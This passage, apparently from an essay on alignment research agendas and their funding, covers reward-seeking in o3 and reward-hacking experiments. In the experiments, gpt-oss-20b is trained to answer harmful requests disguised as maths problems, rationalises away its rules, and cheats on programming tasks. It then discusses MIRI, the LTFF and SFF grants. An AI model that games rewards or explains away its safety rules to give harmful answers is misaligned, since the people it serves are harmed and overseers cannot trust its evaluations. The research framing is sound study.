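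Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about the grader, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner has said he would accept that he was wrong if a system, after ordinary training, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results do not meet the last condition. That condition is demanding, though, because a model could always follow its grader's preferences over its developers' without ever trying to influence the signal.

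Shard theorists could describe the result as a grader shard, a motive that operates in situations resembling training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. That description may be accurate, but it shows that the theory is flexible enough to explain both why a motive for reward should stay weak, as it did in 2022, and why one grew strong. To be tested, the theory would have to predict in advance which kinds of training make such a motive dominate.

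### Training against a trained character

The evidence supports Turner's general claim, that a system's values depend on what training happened to strengthen, better than it supports his specific expectation about reward. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which models trained to hack rewards also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable partly prevented this. The reward was the same either way, so what the model learned must have depended on more than the reward. However, one 2026 study found that training a model on documents that present hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misbehaviour once it learned to hack.

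Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether values from earlier training persist when a model is rewarded for violating them. They first trained OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form.

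The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of new maths-style requests before this second stage of training, and to 82% after 60 steps. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, but had nearly caught up with the original by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. A model whose constitution lacked the rule about harm learned about as slowly as the other models with a constitution, so that rule did not cause the delay.

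This result weakens the hope that a system will protect its values, as Turner's robot does when it declines to press its reward button. The comparison is inexact because Turner had in mind an agent that understands how training would change it and can avoid the experience, whereas gpt-oss-20b is a small model that could not choose its training data. Still, developers who want to instil good values early and rely on them to survive later training would need stronger evidence that those values will last.

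Earlier training did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules did not apply, in one case on the grounds that a prison knife was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a maths problem. This fits shard theory rather well. A model that has learned to consult its rules can reach the rewarded answer by explaining them away, and the reward then reinforces this kind of reasoning.

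The second stage also made behaviour depend on context. The original model gave harmful answers somewhat more often to requests rewritten as computer code, but barely more often to plain requests or those rewritten as a scene in a story. Khursheed and colleagues had deliberately trained it to answer one form and refuse the other, so this shows that training can create a motive with a narrow trigger, not that it usually does. A separate experiment on cheating was less artificial. After training in programming environments that rewarded hacks, the models with the constitution learned to cheat on new programming tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks.

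## What sponsors, funders and other researchers have decided since

In June 2024 MIRI, which had started agent foundations research, stopped funding it. MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI, but as AI improved they became increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in the time left, and they turned to other things.

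MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or turning it into an independent group that used MIRI's administration but had its own restricted funds, and decided against both. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work" in its farewell notice, where no one would expect criticism. The decision is better evidence about the research, because Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work better than any outside reviewer and had supported it for about a decade.

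Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had been out of a job for a little over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. Discussions about his team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting took up more. He set up a page on Patreon, where people could pledge him money each month. He preferred this to regularly justifying his research in grant applications, but did not expect it to become his main income. One person soon pledged $500 a month.

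Demski planned to continue much the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main subject was still tiling agents, the problem that Fallenstein and Kumar had worked on, and more broadly the question of when one mind can justifiably trust another that it cannot predict in detail. But he wanted to work more openly, because MIRI's years of undisclosed research had left him somewhat burned out on secrecy and he thought the lack of feedback had slowed the research significantly.

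### Poor research or too little time

A sponsor may drop a theory because it is wrong or would not help with alignment, or may drop a good theory because it will come too late. One way to tell which reason applies is to ask whether more time would change the sponsor's mind. Suppose a theory needs another 15 years of work and would then have a 30% chance of making advanced AI much safer. It is worth very little if dangerous AI arrives in five years, but a great deal if governments delay such AI by 20 years. The delay would make no difference to the value of a theory that has no bearing on safety.

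MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time. In its 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research across the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Stewart, who edits the newsletter, explained that MIRI had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority.

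But a shortage of time does not fully explain the decision. One reader of the announcement asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research that could use the extra time a halt would provide. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations as a whole to keep supporting it themselves. The staff member still thought it was good on balance that the team existed.

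MIRI's leaders therefore seem to have thought that agent foundations was too slow and less promising than other things they could support, which is much milder than calling it poor. Open Philanthropy's advisors were harsher in 2016, when they generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to reducing the risks.

When a sceptical reader asked which of MIRI's projects had been clear successes, one employee, giving a personal opinion, answered that the agent foundations team felt like a "slam dunk at the time". The employee said the team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The claim about influence is at least partly right, since the vocabulary of agent foundations has spread widely and Google researchers have built on *Embedded Agency*.

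The same employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. It is fair to judge a long shot by its odds at the time. But if a success and a complete failure were both the right bet, donors need other evidence that MIRI estimates odds well. The employee thought MIRI's estimates of its chances had been pretty accurate, but gave no figures.

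Research on natural abstractions has received the most dismissive recent assessments. In *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth restated his aim of making interpretability reliable enough to direct an AI system's planning at a well-chosen concept. One reader replied that the theory was overly simplistic and "probably basically useless", because Wentworth and Lorell had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory. Another agreed, and guessed that at least 10,000 other contributions to our understanding of concepts were as important as theirs.

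Both readers said that the work was poor and that more time would not help unless Wentworth and Lorell changed their method. Neither had examined the theory as closely as Soares had in 2023, or as Chan, Lang and Jenner had that year. The first had not followed the work in detail since summer 2024, and the second said the comment mostly stated a position and gave few arguments.

The first reader also complained about the slow pace of the work. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell still believed in their direction, but estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. The reader did not see progress to match.

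### Who still works on the agendas, and who pays them

Former members of MIRI's team did not find another institution to replace MIRI. One supporter had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own direction. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to SFF on behalf of several researchers. AFFINE received what one of its organisers called relatively small amounts, and the researchers mostly continued to apply for money individually.

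SFF's 2025 recommendations show how much its three groups of recommenders, called tracks, wanted to give to theorists. The "mean" column gives the figures for SFF's simulated average recommender.

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research programme | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
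| Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| CORAL, Kosoy's group | $47,000 | $71,000 | $0 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $0 | $64,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $79,000 |

These six recommendations come to $1,465,000, about 4% of the round. Even the simulated average recommender allocated something to each of them, so they did not depend on a single enthusiast. The recommenders also had more to choose from than in earlier years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a recommender on the freedom track, recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had struggled to find worthy applications in his first round, in 2021. By 2025 there were more good ones than he and his colleagues could support.

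The three recommenders on the fairness track allocated nothing to any of the six. They had only about $1.8 million to give and may have been looking for something else, so their decision doesn't show what they thought of the mathematics. But they were willing to fund some work outside their track's theme, since they recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, a technical safety organisation.

Half of Eisenstat's money goes through MIRI, which decided in 2024 not to provide a similar service for the whole agent foundations team. His theory of condensation is close to Wentworth's work, and *Natural Abstractions*, an entry in an online catalogue of alignment research, lists both men under the same heading. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. The entry also lists a paper on factored sets, Garrabrant's neighbouring theory, which Garrabrant and Eisenstat wrote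 with several others, including Leon Lang, one of the three critical reviewers of 2023.

Agent foundations as a whole is also small. Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University, is open to applications for about 35 places, according to a notice on researcher Matt Dellago's LessWrong page. This is only a rough guide to how many people work in the field, because conferences include visitors and leave out people who cannot travel.

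Wentworth's agenda has gained at least one full-time researcher. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) wrote that she had begun working with him on natural abstractions in January, after managing MIRI's communications team and helping Yudkowsky launch a book. A few hours of his explanations gave her about a week of material to study. She found that he had never properly written down many of the ideas he had developed, and she planned to write them up. She was waiting to hear whether SFF would fund her.

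The LTFF had run into the same difficulty. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, one of its evaluators questioned Wentworth in public before finishing an assessment of his application. The evaluator liked much of his earlier work but noted that he had written little about his current direction. A funder reviewing his plan may therefore have to talk to him at length first. In 2025 SFF awarded him $258,000, including a $200,000 advance granted before the recommenders had finished.

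Kosoy has the most support from outside the original circle. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that pays her salary, reported that she and her team had funding from AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027. According to her profile on an online forum, she is also a doctoral student at the Technion in the group of Shay Moran, a learning theorist who advised her on an earlier paper. Her doctoral research is the same as her CORAL research, so academic learning theorists now see it regularly.

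The learning-theoretic agenda continues. In the funding request that received no donations, Kosoy listed its main subjects: how learners can take advantage of a world made of reusable parts, how agents can reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about each other. Her team at the time was herself and Appel.

Shard theory has no comparable programme. Turner had moved to Google DeepMind by 2024, and neither he nor Pope is on SFF's list for 2025. DeepMind's decision to hire Turner supports the LTFF's high opinion of his ability, but is little evidence for or against shard theory.

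### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF closed in August 2026 for reasons mostly unrelated to these agendas. Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders had entered AI safety and that he and his colleagues had other work they thought was more valuable. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, had also created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. Parikh found that the charity's preferences were affecting what he would consider funding, so some independent researchers may have become harder to fund regardless of the quality of their work.

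EA Funds opened a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new full-time team and about $1 million in initial funding. It accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, and expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and rarely above $300,000. The LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $43,000.

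The new fund's priority is to help people start new projects. Its staff expect much more money for AI safety and think the field has too few organisations that could use it. A first grant like the $30,000 Wentworth received in 2019 would fit this priority well. A renewal like his $200,000 in 2023 would be unusually large for the fund, and a seven-year-old agenda is hardly an early-stage project. The fund is therefore more likely to support unknown theorists than established ones.

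It is harder to predict how the fund will judge a theorist. Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers seldom understand any one area deeply, so they find it hard to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook. For that reason, the LTFF had relied on people who mostly did other work. The head of the new fund, Lowe Lundin, has a background in consulting, grantmaking and venture capital, so he will presumably need advice on mathematical proposals. If he asks the same referees as the LTFF did, applicants without connections may gain less from the open application process than one would expect.

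Donors will at least be able to read some of his reasons, because the fund has promised quarterly reports that explain representative grants. It asks donors to judge it by those explanations. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, decided that it could not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a new fund with a different team and scope.

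The LTFF's former managers kept control of about three quarters of its remaining money, roughly $2.8 million. They planned to distribute it mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 using methods developed for SFF. The platform's donors can defer to evaluators, much as Jaan Tallinn defers to SFF's recommenders. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the donors expected in the first round.

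Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, estimates how long a donor should spend on a round. A donor who already has a trusted evaluator needs two or three hours. One who has to find evaluators to trust should allow about ten hours to read their work and watch their debates, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. Reviewing projects therefore takes about five times as long as deciding whom to trust, which is a practical reason why trust-based funding persists even among donors who would rather judge the work.

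### How much a renewed grant tells us

Many of the people in this system have more than one role. Habryka wrote the LTFF's reasons for grants to Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that receives Wentworth and Lorell's SFF money on their behalf and operates LessWrong, where they publish much of their work. Tallinn pays for most of SFF's grants, and two of SFF's recommenders in 2025 came from MIRI. None of this is improper, and some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small.

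Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader of Parikh's announcement welcomed this but thought choosing grant recipients posed a more important conflict, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this acceptable as long as everyone acknowledged it.

The overlap also means that several grants may be little more evidence than one. Suppose a referee recommends 60% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones. A recommendation doubles the odds that an agenda is good. If four funders get recommendations from four referees who judge independently, the odds multiply by 16, but if all four rely on the same referee, the odds only double. The evidence for Wentworth and Kosoy is somewhere in between, because their funders shared some referees and also formed opinions of their own.

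A funder can also renew a grant with little confidence in the research. The grant SFF recommended for Wentworth in 2025 was less than 1% of the round's total, so a recommender could support it while thinking his theory would probably fail.

A grant is more informative when the funder has many other options and fewer ties to the applicant. The British bodies that support Kosoy come closer to this than SFF does. AISI's Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so its staff had plenty of other alignment research to support. Wentworth has no similar backing from outside the alignment community.

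A decision to stop can be even more informative when it comes from people who were inclined to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped create agent foundations, employed its main researchers and thought well of their work. When they gave up on getting results in time, that was stronger evidence about the agenda's prospects than another grant from a friendly funder would have been. But their estimate of the time left depended on their views about AI progress overall. Someone who expects more time, or a successful halt to AI development, could accept everything they said about the research and still fund it.
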